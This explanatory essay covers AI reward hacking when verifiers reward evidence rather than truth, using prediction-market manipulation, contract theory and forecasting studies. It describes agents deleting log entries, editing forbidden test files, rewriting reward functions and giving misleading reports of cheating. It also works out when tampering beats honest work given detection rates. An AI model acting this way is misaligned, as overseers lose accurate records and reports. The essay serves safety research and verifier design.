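# Rewarding AI on verifiable evidence rather than truth, and the incentive to shape the evidence

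## What does it mean to reward an agent on evidence rather than truth?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system, or agent, takes actions, and a procedure returns a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that preceded a high reward more likely. The agent's way of choosing actions is called its policy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the variety that has driven recent progress in reasoning models, the reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on it.

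A verifier uses evidence to judge facts about the world. It might use a test result to judge whether software is correct, a log entry to judge whether a parcel arrived, or a news report to judge whether a minister resigned. Most of the time the evidence matches the facts, so rewarding an agent on the evidence works as well as rewarding it on the truth. Where the two can differ, the agent can also get the reward by changing the evidence and leaving the facts as they are.

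### From event to reward

The path to a reward has four stages. First, an event happens or doesn't. Either way, there is a record, meaning whatever evidence the settling procedure can take in, such as a log, a sensor reading, an article or a price. A resolver, which may be a program, a vote, a company's staff or an AI judge, then uses the record to make an official decision, called the resolution. The resolution determines the reward. If D is the record and f is the resolver, the reward depends on f(D), and the event affects it only through D.

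Suppose an agent is told to "fix the bug" in a function that counts the days between two dates but goes wrong in leap years. The event is that the function now gives the right count for every pair of dates. The record is the output of twenty tests. The resolver is a script that searches this output for failures and returns a pass if it finds none. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise.

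Each link can fail, starting with the one from event to record. Twenty tests cover only twenty pairs of dates, so a function that is right on those and wrong elsewhere passes them all. The record is then accurate but incomplete, which is common. A 2026 audit by Rajan, cited in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems, accept an incorrect patch. An agent can also store the expected outputs and return them. Official test suites carry this risk because they are public, so *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, also grades on modified tests whose answers the agent has never seen.

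The record itself can be false. If the tests run a compiled program that the agent left in its workspace, that program may not match the source code. The grader in *Multi-step SWE* therefore rebuilds everything from source, and it shuts down the agent's processes before computing the reward. The resolver in the leap-year example has a different flaw. Its script looks for failures and declares a pass when no test ran, so an agent could earn full marks by breaking the build, whereas in the benchmark a failed build, a missing test case or a timeout scores zero. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined realistic bugs in verifiers for mathematics, code and the structured messages that models use to operate other software. It found that plain search and simple learning methods were enough to exploit the bugs and earn high reward for wrong work. An agent that can write to the file holding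 its score can set the score directly, without running any tests.

Researchers call all of this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws finer distinctions. In one of its examples, a hypothetical self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. The car has tampered with the input to the reward function, which in the chain above is an attack on the record. An agent that rewrites the program computing its reward tampers with the function itself, which is an attack on the resolver. The twenty-date function does neither, because it exploits the reward process as it stands.

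*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal research note from ARC, uses an example to show why an outside observer has trouble telling whether a record matches the facts. A diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the security cameras will show over the next hour. A prediction that the diamond stays visible is consistent with the diamond staying in the vault, but also with a thief tampering with the cameras. The model may have information that distinguishes the two cases. Getting the model to report that information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Friedl et al. (2026) formally define as training an agent to report its beliefs honestly even about things its questioner cannot see.

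The damage a loose verifier does is usually unknown, because measuring it requires access to the truth, which the verifier lacks. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. A set of access rules allows or blocks requests, of which 124,416 are possible, and a model explains each decision by citing the features of the request that produced it. A program can compute exactly which features mattered, so each explanation can be given an exact score. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a laxer score, which measured only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so extra features were not penalized. The model learned to cite unnecessary features, and in one late answer it cited eight when three were enough. Its lax score ended at 0.940, while its exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The same training on the exact score raised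 that score to 0.871 on average.

In that experiment, having a language model do part of the checking did no harm, because its mistakes didn't change the order of better and worse answers, and training acts on that order. The lax score did harm in all ten replications, though the amount varied.

### Prediction markets and oracles

The same chain applies to prediction markets. A common binary contract pays $1 if an event occurs and $0 if it does not. Suppose it trades at 60 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and one who puts it at 50% expects to gain by selling. This is why practitioners often read the price as a probability, as Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. The money comes from other traders. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of blockchain-based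 markets, describes the usual method, in which a trader pays in $1 and receives one Yes share and one No share. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the operator bears no risk. A wrong resolution moves money from one group of traders to another, and both groups can calculate the amount beforehand.

Somebody has to declare which share pays. This is hard on a blockchain, where many computers run the contract as a program independently and must all get the same result. If the program looked up a web page, the computers could get different replies. The contract instead gets the outside fact through a mechanism called an oracle. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange that does not run on a blockchain, has its own staff do the equivalent job by checking sources listed in advance in the contract. Polymarket, a blockchain market, has used an oracle that accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges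 it, and that settles disputes by a vote among holders of a token called UMA.

Strictly, the price is an estimate of the chance that the market resolves Yes. If the event has a 70% chance of happening and the resolver errs one time in ten in either direction, a Yes share is worth 66% of its payout, because the chance of a Yes resolution is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

This makes the markets a useful real-world test for anyone who designs rewards for AI. The payoff depends on a resolution, which strangers attack for money, often in public. Rahman and colleagues follow one market, with $44 million in trading, on whom an HBO documentary would name as the inventor of Bitcoin. Within days, a fake leaked email from an HBO executive appeared, along with fake closing credits and a post from a long-dormant account claiming an interview for the film. Prices moved on the true reports but barely on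 the fakes. That was a good result for the traders, but the forgeries were aimed at them and not at the resolver. The two settings may also merge. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that AI agents hire one another through blockchain contracts, with an AI judge as the oracle that decides whether the work meets the terms.

The comparison is weak in one important respect: a trader who cheats knows the rules and decides to break them, while a policy in training may have no concept of a rule or a test. The policy produces many varied attempts, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. If some pass through a loophole, using the loophole becomes a habit. Economic models of AI incentives can leave this difference aside. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), for example, assumes only that the agent behaves as if it were maximizing something.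 But the difference matters for remedies. The threat of a fine deters a trader who has never paid one, whereas a penalty shapes a policy mostly through the cases in which training actually applied it. A policy can also try a verifier thousands of times for free, while each attack on a market costs money. The distinction is less sharp for language models, which can read a grading script much as a trader reads a rulebook.

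### Ways to profit from a resolution

*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) sorts conduct in these markets into four channels. A contract in such a market might depend on whether the temperature at a city's airport will reach 30°C on Saturday.

Market-price manipulation moves the quoted price, or an index that feeds it, without changing the event or its valid resolution. A trader might buy heavily, let others follow, and sell before the price falls back. Outcome manipulation changes the event itself. A footballer can easily do this by missing a penalty, but nobody can do it to the weather. Resolution manipulation changes, delays, censors or strategically exploits the mechanism that maps evidence to a payout, for instance by bribing the people who vote. Informed trading uses information that the public price does not yet reflect,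 and changes nothing. A meteorologist could do it with unpublished data. Nechepurenko says its legality depends on the trader's duties and the jurisdiction.

If a trader holds a lighter under the airport thermometer, the air over the city gets no warmer, so the event has not changed. The resolver reads the published figure and applies the rule correctly, so the procedure is intact too. The price will move, but only as a consequence of the false reading. The closest of the four is resolution manipulation, and Nechepurenko lists evidence among the things at stake in that channel. But the definition concerns the mechanism that processes evidence, and here that mechanism worked correctly on a false input. If the contract's wording makes the published reading the event, then the lighter may have changed the event in the contract's terms. But the contract's author chose the reading to represent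 the temperature, which it no longer does when the thermometer is heated by a lighter.

Evidence tampering, which means changing the record of an event without changing the event, is better treated as a fifth category. It also needs different protections. A fence or a second sensor might protect a thermometer, but reforming voting or trading rules would not. Rahman and colleagues identify the same gap when they note that an oracle can faithfully report a corrupt source.

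| Conduct | What changes | Temperature market | "Fix the bug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-price manipulation | The quoted price | Buy heavily, sell before the price falls back | No counterpart |
| Outcome manipulation | The event | Out of reach | Repair the function |
| Evidence tampering | The record | Heat the thermometer | Leave a doctored program for the tests to run |
| Resolution manipulation | The resolver, or the use made of its flaws | Bribe the voters | Edit the grading script |
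| Informed trading | Nothing | Trade on unpublished weather data | Recall the published fix from training data |

The second row shows a difference between markets and training. Changing an event to collect a payout is an abuse in a market, but an AI developer sets a coding task so that the agent will change the outcome. The developer also wants every other route to the reward to be closed or not worth taking.

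### Observable and verifiable

Economists met this problem in employment and supply contracts. A court is a resolver too, and it can enforce only what someone can prove to it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for that year's economics prize, notes that a court may be unable to verify an action even when the employer can describe it in advance and see the worker take it. Such an action is observable but not verifiable, so a court can't enforce a payment that depends on it. The leap-year patch can be such a case. A programmer who opens the file may see at once that it is a table of twenty stored answers, but this has no effect on the reward if the reward comes only from the test script.

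A contract can sometimes be designed to reveal a fact that the parties can observe but a court cannot check. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains a scheme by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole for a coal mine whose costs are visible to its customer, a power plant, but not to a court. The mine's manager announces a cost, and a higher cost brings higher pay. Suppose the true cost is 60 and the manager announces 80. The plant may challenge the announcement and name 60. The manager then pays a large fine to a third party and receives an offer to supply coal at 70, halfway between the two figures. The mine would lose money at that price if its costs were really 80, so accepting the offer exposes the lie, and the plant collects the fine. If the manager refuses, the plant pays a fine for a false challenge. A manager who foresees this announces the true cost, and the court needs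 to examine only the announcement and the response to the offer. Hart knew of no one who had used the scheme, and took this as a sign that people are less rational than it requires. Polymarket's oracle also invites challenges backed by money, but it settles disputes by a vote rather than with an offer that only a liar would accept.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) brought the theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They treat the reward function as a contract that is bound to be incomplete, because designers cannot foresee every circumstance and some of what they care about is "unobservable or, if observable, unverifiable" by whoever enforces the terms. They therefore consider misspecified rewards routine and think the useful question is how to design well despite them. They draw one lesson from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's work on jobs with several parts. Paying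 teachers by test scores pulls effort away from the teaching that tests miss, so a flat salary can be better. For AI, this means a designer should sometimes leave an easily checked result out of the reward.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system can have a conflict of interest with its designer even though, unlike an employee, it has only the goal its designer set. The conflict arises when the goal as stated differs from the goal as meant, because the system pursues the stated one. They also argue that the problem is worse for machines in one respect. A human mover paid per box will still walk around a vase in the way, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract. A robot with the same reward lacks these unwritten terms unless someone supplies them. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls their framework mostly conceptual, and *Societal Alignment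 Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes its implications for language models as underexplored.

Wang and Huang model this mathematically, using a task with several qualities and an evaluation that covers only some of them. Let w be what a quality is worth to the designer, r the reward attached to it, and λ, between 0 and 1, the degree to which the agent's behavior follows the evaluation instead of the designer's aims. The agent then acts as if a measured quality had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. Suppose the tested and untested behavior of some code matter equally, with w and r both equal to 1, and quality grows with the square root of effort. An even split of effort would be best for the designer, but the agent puts 80% of its effort into what the tests cover when λ is 0.5, and 99% when λ is 0.9.

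From this, Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and not a bug that engineers can fix. They prove only that the split of effort differs from the ideal one, which is a weaker claim because the loss may be slight when λ is small. Their theorem also covers only neglect, the effort an agent withholds from whatever the evaluation leaves out. They conjecture, with a partial analysis, that above some level of capability an agent benefits more from degrading the evaluation itself than from gaming it from within.

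## When does changing the record pay better than changing the world?

Wang and Huang's conjecture concerns highly capable agents, but even a simple agent can gain more by altering a record than by doing the work it is supposed to reflect. Whether it does depends on how much effort each option takes, how reliably each produces the record that earns the reward, and how much the agent would lose if someone noticed the alteration.

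Suppose an AI agent maintains a server, and its operator rewards it if the server's log shows no outage that month. In this invented example, the reward, B, is 100, and effort is measured in the same units. If the agent does nothing, there is a 0.2 chance of a clean log. Honest maintenance takes 40 units of effort and raises that chance to 0.8, so the agent gains 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20 compared with doing nothing. Deleting the outages from the log takes only 5 units of effort and raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.95, for a gain of 0.75 × 100 − 5 = 70.

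If an auditor detects the deletion with probability d and imposes a penalty F, the expected gain from tampering falls to 70 − dF. Honesty then yields more only if dF exceeds 50. At a detection rate of 10%, the penalty must exceed 500, five times the reward.

For the general case, let p be the chance of a favorable record under honest work and q the chance under tampering, and let c and k be what the two courses cost. Honest work beats tampering when

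dF > (q − p)B + (c − k).

In the example, the right-hand side is 15 + 35. The 15 comes from tampering being a more reliable way to produce a clean log, and the 35 from it taking less effort. If a designer raises the reward tenfold to encourage effort, the 15 becomes 150, and the expected penalty must exceed 185 to deter tampering. Larger rewards make tampering more attractive whenever it is the more reliable way to get a clean log.

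Tampering is also more attractive when the task is difficult. If maintenance raised the chance of a clean log only from 0.2 to 0.3, the agent would spend 40 to gain 10 in expected reward. Its best honest option would then be to do nothing, and dF would have to exceed 70 to deter tampering. Once an outage has occurred, an untouched log will show it, so honest work can no longer earn the reward. Deleting the entry is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90 before any penalty.

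In this formula, a 10% chance of losing 500 deters as much as a 50% chance of losing 100. But deterrence research cited in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) found that the certainty of being caught matters more to people than the severity of the punishment. A penalty also works only if the agent has something to lose. Some blockchain oracles make voters deposit money for this reason, but a training reward often can't fall below zero.

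Ozer and Nti tested whether the prospect of detection changes what coding agents do. They wrote 20 small programming tasks with five tests each, and one test in every task contradicted the written specification, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions said that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed, and they prohibited changes to the test file. An agent cheated if it edited that file or rewrote its program to satisfy the wrong test. In half the runs, the instructions added that a human auditor would review every file change. This notice mentioned no penalty, so the experiment tests the effect of detection (d) without a penalty (F). Across five models, the notice lowered the odds of cheating by an estimated 40%, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Sol went from cheating in 97% of runs to 75%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed.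 Kimi K3, added later, went from cheating in 57 of 60 runs to 26 of 60.

### Four ways to shape a record

Deleting log entries is a way of fabricating evidence. An agent can also withhold evidence, choose when to submit it, or argue about what it means. If the operator has five servers, the agent might hand over accurate logs for only four. It might submit the log on the 28th because it expects a restart on the 29th to fail. Or it might hand over everything and argue that a server that took 40 seconds to answer each request was slow but not down.

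An auditor with a backup copy can prove that someone deleted an entry. Withholding leaves no false entry to find, so the auditor can detect it only by knowing that a fifth server exists. Choosing the moment often breaks no rule, in which case F is zero however high d is. Arguing happens in the open and requires only words. It tries to persuade the resolver without changing the record, so its success depends on who has the final say over the wording.

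The agents in Ozer and Nti's experiment often combined these methods. Qwen edited the forbidden test file in 18 of its 120 runs and described one edit as fixing a bug in the tests. Three models cheated in the main study, and only 72 of their 264 reports on cheating runs clearly explained the conflict between the test and the specification. In the other reports, the agent partly disclosed the conflict, left it out or misrepresented the code. After such a cheat, a report that all five tests pass is literally true.

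Theorists have paid less attention to timing, but *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies a related problem. An employer has a worker on probation who may be good or bad, and at every moment can hire, fire or pay for more testing. A bad worker sees which test is coming and can put effort into faking the result. The more a single test can reveal, the more a bad worker gains by faking it, so an employer who wants to deter faking can learn only a limited amount at a time. The employer ends up either deciding correctly after a costly delay or deciding at once and risking a mistake. For the server's operator, this suggests spreading many small checks over the month and paying only once they are done. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) finds that giving tests together can be better or worse than giving them in sequence, depending on whether the agent manipulates its results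 or really improves.

### When silence gives the answer away

Withholding fails completely under some conditions, though it looks like the safest of the four methods. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may keep quiet about the number, but can't lie. Suppose a seller promises at least six apples. A seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more, so buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that an unlabeled box holds none. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number. Economists call this unraveling, because each seller who discloses lowers what buyers expect of those who stay quiet.

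*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. A resolver can also assume the worst about missing evidence, as *Multi-step SWE* does with missing test cases. If the operator treats a missing log as proof of an outage, the agent gains nothing by losing the log.

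Unraveling needs several conditions. One is that nobody can lie, which in markets means buyers can easily check claims or the law punishes false ones. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, the result depends on strong antifraud laws. An agent that can fabricate a log doesn't need to withhold one. Disclosure also has to be free. Suppose buyers think a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and pay for the number they expect. If a label costs as much as 10 apples, sellers label only boxes with more than 20, and the rest sell as if they held 10.

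Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Suppose labels are free, but half of all sellers have never counted their apples, and buyers can't tell them from sellers who are hiding a low count. Sellers who know they have fewer than about 41 apples then leave their boxes unlabeled, and an unlabeled box sells as if it held about 41. Similarly, if disk failures sometimes destroy logs, a missing log doesn't prove that the server agent is hiding something. *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that saying nothing may also be the better choice when the informed party doesn't know what the audience wants to hear.

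Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." AI agents break this condition more easily than any other, because an agent can run a test many times and submit one result. If a program passes an unreliable test one time in five, ten runs will include at least one pass 89% of the time. A resolver who sees one passing run, and doesn't know about the other nine, can't see that there is an omission to be suspicious of. A log of every run, kept outside the agent's control, restores the condition.

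Limited attention can also prevent full disclosure. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only k pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the k most favorable. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item presented, but he still learns less than he would under full disclosure. This is one reason to look for payment rules that reward unfavorable evidence.

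### Why some falsification survives a good contract

The natural response to fabrication is a contract under which nobody gains by it. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) derives such contracts for two people who share the risk of an uncertain income, which one of them can misrepresent at a cost. The payment is constant over a range of low incomes. Above that range, it rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income, slowly enough that a small lie would cost more than the liar would gain from it.

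The server reward has the opposite shape. It jumps from 0 to 100 when outages fall from one to none, so deleting a single entry can earn the whole amount. If the operator instead gave a reward of 3 for each day without an outage, and each deletion still subtracted 5, deleting one day's outage would leave the agent worse off. But the agent would also have less reason to work honestly for an outage-free day.

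Lacker and Weinberg found that the best contract may involve some falsification, except at the highest incomes. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, show how this can happen when a test leads to approval or rejection. One of their examples is car emissions regulation, where manufacturers have installed devices that cut emissions only under test conditions.

Suppose a regulator scores cars from 0 to 100 and wants to approve those that deserve at least 50. Approval is worth 100 to the manufacturer, and each point of exaggeration costs 10. If the pass mark is 50, manufacturers profit from exaggerating the score of any car that deserves between 40 and 50, so bad cars get approved. If the pass mark is 60, a car that deserves 55 needs five points of exaggeration, which cost 50, so its manufacturer exaggerates. A car that deserves 45 needs fifteen points, which cost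 150, so its manufacturer doesn't. A car that deserves exactly 50 breaks even. With the higher pass mark, the regulator makes the right decision on every car, although those that deserve between 50 and 60 pass with exaggerated scores.

Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification. The regulator can't get the same result by approving honest readings of 50 and above, because the manufacturer of the 45-point car would pay 50 to fake a passing reading. The high pass mark works because manufacturers of bad cars have to falsify their readings by more. It still wastes money, since manufacturers of good cars pay to fake results for cars that should be approved anyway.

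This becomes harder as faking gets cheaper. Suppose a point costs only 1, and cars are spread evenly over the scale. Even with a pass mark of 100, a manufacturer can raise a car's reading from 30 to 100 for 70 and keep the remaining 30. The best test then gives a car with a reading of 30 a 30% chance of approval, so that its manufacturer gains nothing by faking. This means the regulator knowingly approves some bad cars. In other cases with low costs, it also has to reject some good ones. When faking costs nothing, no test of this kind conveys any information. The solution is to detect how much falsification has taken place and give suspicious results less weight.

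An AI agent that can write to its own log is close to that last case. A manufacturer may find a large exaggeration harder than a small one, but an agent can type 100 as easily as 51, so raising the pass mark does not help. Training would also reinforce the productive kind of falsification along with the rest. A regulator can tolerate false readings if the right cars end up on the road, but a developer who did so would be teaching the agent to produce them.

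### Paths from action to reward

The comparison between changing the record and changing the world applies only if the agent can influence the record. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check this with a causal influence diagram. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for its reward and circles for everything else, and arrows show what affects what. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision's effect on that variable, considered apart from the decision's other effects, changes the agent's expected reward. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward.

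In the server example, the operator wants the agent to use this chain:

decision → state of the server → log → reward.

If the agent has permission to edit the log, there is also a shorter one:

decision → log → reward.

The agent's decision can affect the log directly or through the world, and the agent may have an incentive to influence it either way. The operator has to remove the direct path, for instance by having a separate machine write the log to storage that the agent can't reach. In their analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues add a variable for the relationship between the true state and what the reward function observes. They count a change in that relationship as tampering only if the agent pushes it outside its intended range, since harmless acts such as turning a robot's head also change what its camera picks up.

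An agent sometimes can't do its task without influencing something its reward depends on. A system rewarded for clicks on the posts it recommends may get more clicks by making users' opinions more extreme, and it can't show posts without having some effect on opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts each user would have made based on their original opinions. The system then gains nothing by changing anyone's mind, provided the predictions don't already include the effects of earlier posts. A forecaster's reward can have the same weakness if the forecast influences the event it predicts.

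One remedy for tampering with the reward function is to have the agent judge its plans by its current function, so that it gains nothing from a more generous one later. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly gives more reward for rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also alter the function by stepping on certain squares. A standard agent does best by making both objects valuable and collecting both. An agent that judges plans by its current function avoids the user and collects rocks if it foresees how a correction would change its later behavior. If it plans as though a correction would not affect its later choices, it lets the correction happen and collects diamonds. These are calculations about ideal agents in a toy world, but they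 show that an agent with no incentive to rewrite its reward function can still have an incentive to protect a bad one.

Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't protect that function's inputs from tampering. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens, and it gets the maximum reward by covering the whole view. If the agent also navigates by that camera, it can no longer see where it is going. This drawback disappears when the reward function has its own source of information. A log that exists only for grading is such a source, so the server agent loses nothing useful by falsifying it.

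The designers could instead base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think this can work if the reward function can interpret those beliefs accurately, but doing so is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The approach also needs observations that sometimes reveal real progress.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that one thing may affect another. It also can't compare the strength of two incentives. An operator who can't remove the direct arrow has to make changing the record less worthwhile than changing the world, by making tampering difficult or likely to be found out.

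### What training adds

An agent can learn to tamper with the record without calculating or meaning to deceive, because training also reinforces tampering that began by accident. Everitt and colleagues leave open how much causal reasoning an agent needs to tamper, and they quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension".

A simplified version of training shows how fast this can happen. Suppose one attempt in a thousand tampers with the server log, the rest are honest maintenance, and each round of training makes a behavior more or less common in proportion to its average reward. If tampering produces a clean log 95% of the time and honest work does so 80% of the time, tampering makes up half of all attempts after about 40 rounds. If honest work succeeds only 20% of the time, tampering passes half in the fifth round. The effort figures of 40 and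 5 don't affect these results unless the designer has built them into the reward.

If an auditor gives every detected attempt a score of zero, the lowest possible, the auditor has to catch more than 16% of attempts in the easier case and more than 79% in the harder one to stop tampering from spreading. Rare detection is still a problem when the scale allows a severe penalty. At a detection rate of 1%, a hundred tampered attempts have a 37% chance of all going unpenalized. And if the auditor catches only clumsy deletions, careful ones keep earning the reward.

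In this simple model, a behavior the agent never tries can't spread. But real language models also generalize from one behavior to another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to. They did so in fewer than 1% of cases, and ordinary training may not resemble the artificial curriculum used in the experiment. However, neither retraining the models to stop gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior.

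Tampering is therefore more likely when the agent can influence the record, the checks are weak and honest success is rare. The agent can sometimes influence the record in less obvious ways than editing it directly. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the agent could edit the test file, but it did so in only 27 of the 264 cheating runs in the main study. In the other 237, it rewrote its own program to satisfy the wrong test, so locking the file would have prevented at most about a tenth of the cheating.

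The experiment was also an extreme case of honest success being rare, since no honest program could pass. Three of the five models in the main study cheated in 65% to 86% of runs, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did in 240 runs, so the incentive alone does not determine whether a model cheats. Among the three that cheated, telling the agent that it had repeatedly failed and been criticized raised the rate from 68% to 86%, in an unplanned analysis. The researchers then added a sentence telling agents to follow the specification, leave the contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and saying that this was an acceptable outcome. In 280 further runs, none of the seven models tested cheated. Some of the earlier cheating may have come from confusion about which instruction took priority, but the added sentence also gave agents an honest way to succeed, which the original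 task lacked.

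## What do AI forecasters learn when settled bets are their reward?

Ozer and Nti deliberately planted a wrong test in every task, whereas developers who train AI forecasters take their grades from an outside source, often a prediction market, and inherit any mistakes in them. A language model reads a question, such as whether a minister will resign by June 30, and states a probability p of Yes. Once the question resolves, the developer sets y to 1 for Yes or 0 for No and gives the model a reward of −(p − y)². Forecasters call the squared error the Brier score, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is Yes and 0.64 if it is No. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

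The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster that can't affect the outcome does best by stating its true probability. If the real chance of a Yes is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p equals q. The second comes from the uncertainty of the outcome itself, so an honest forecaster can reduce it only by making the outcome less uncertain.

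### Training on resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw every question once, in chronological order, because repeated passes would have taught it the answers. In a larger run, the researchers added 100,000 software-generated questions.

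A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, because the training algorithm can distort it. A common algorithm called GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards. Its standard version divides the differences by their spread. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model answers 90% once and 100% once. If the event happens, the 100% answer scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, that answer scores worse by 0.19, so the 90% answer is better on average. Dividing by the spread makes the two differences the same size, so the 100% answer, which wins nine times in ten, does better on average. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, 39.3% of forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100% with the standard version, compared with 7.9% without the division.

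Prediction markets supply a limited number of questions, most of them with Yes or No answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write questions from about 248,000 news articles and filter them, which left about 52,000 questions. An 8-billion-parameter model had to name an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and give a probability that it was right. When the reward was a version of the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, since a correct low-confidence guess added very little to the reward. A bonus for correct answers cut this to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, so it gives the model no reason to misstate it.

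In both earlier studies, the researchers chose what the model read. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let a 35-billion-parameter model run its own searches while training on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. Filters removed anything published after each question's cutoff date.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for such filters by asking about the next day. Each evening at 20:00, the system gives an agent about 500 questions drawn from 72 websites, such as whether the high in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The agent must search the web at least once before it answers. At 20:30 the next evening, a program written for each source looks up the result, and the agent trains on the rewards. Over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable answer by the time of the lookup, and the researchers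 discarded them. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days of training.

Outcomes are a noisy measure of forecasting skill. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 research runs on 30 live Polymarket questions and found that runs with flawed reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without detected flaws. They therefore trained their forecaster on grades from another language model, which assessed its searching and reasoning without knowing the outcome. An agent can't raise such a grade by changing the event or how the question is resolved, but the grade is based on the agent's own written work, which it controls completely.

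The table gives Brier scores for three of the trained models, the best untrained model in each study, and the market or human forecasters. Scores in different rows aren't comparable because the questions differ.

| Study | Test questions | Trained model | Best rival model | Market or human forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 1,265 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI o1) | 0.151 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 265 | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |
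| Chai and colleagues | 126 | 0.147 | 0.153 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 0.134 |

Small trained models have matched or beaten much larger ones, but not the market. Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat Claude Opus 4.5 with a Brier score of 0.254, but the margin was tiny, and answering 50% to every question would have beaten both models with 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10 and 90 cents and hid the price from the models. Training had clearer effects on reliability. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast rose from 79% to nearly all.

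### Predicting the event or predicting the resolver

A model trained on market resolutions learns to predict resolutions, including wrong ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyzes a closely related problem, using the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about what is happening in the vault, using human answers as labels. One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers from the system's own inferences about the vault. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video still shows it, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

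The two reporters give identical answers where people judge correctly, so they get the same score in training. The human simulator scores higher when a person makes a mistake, because it copies the mistake.

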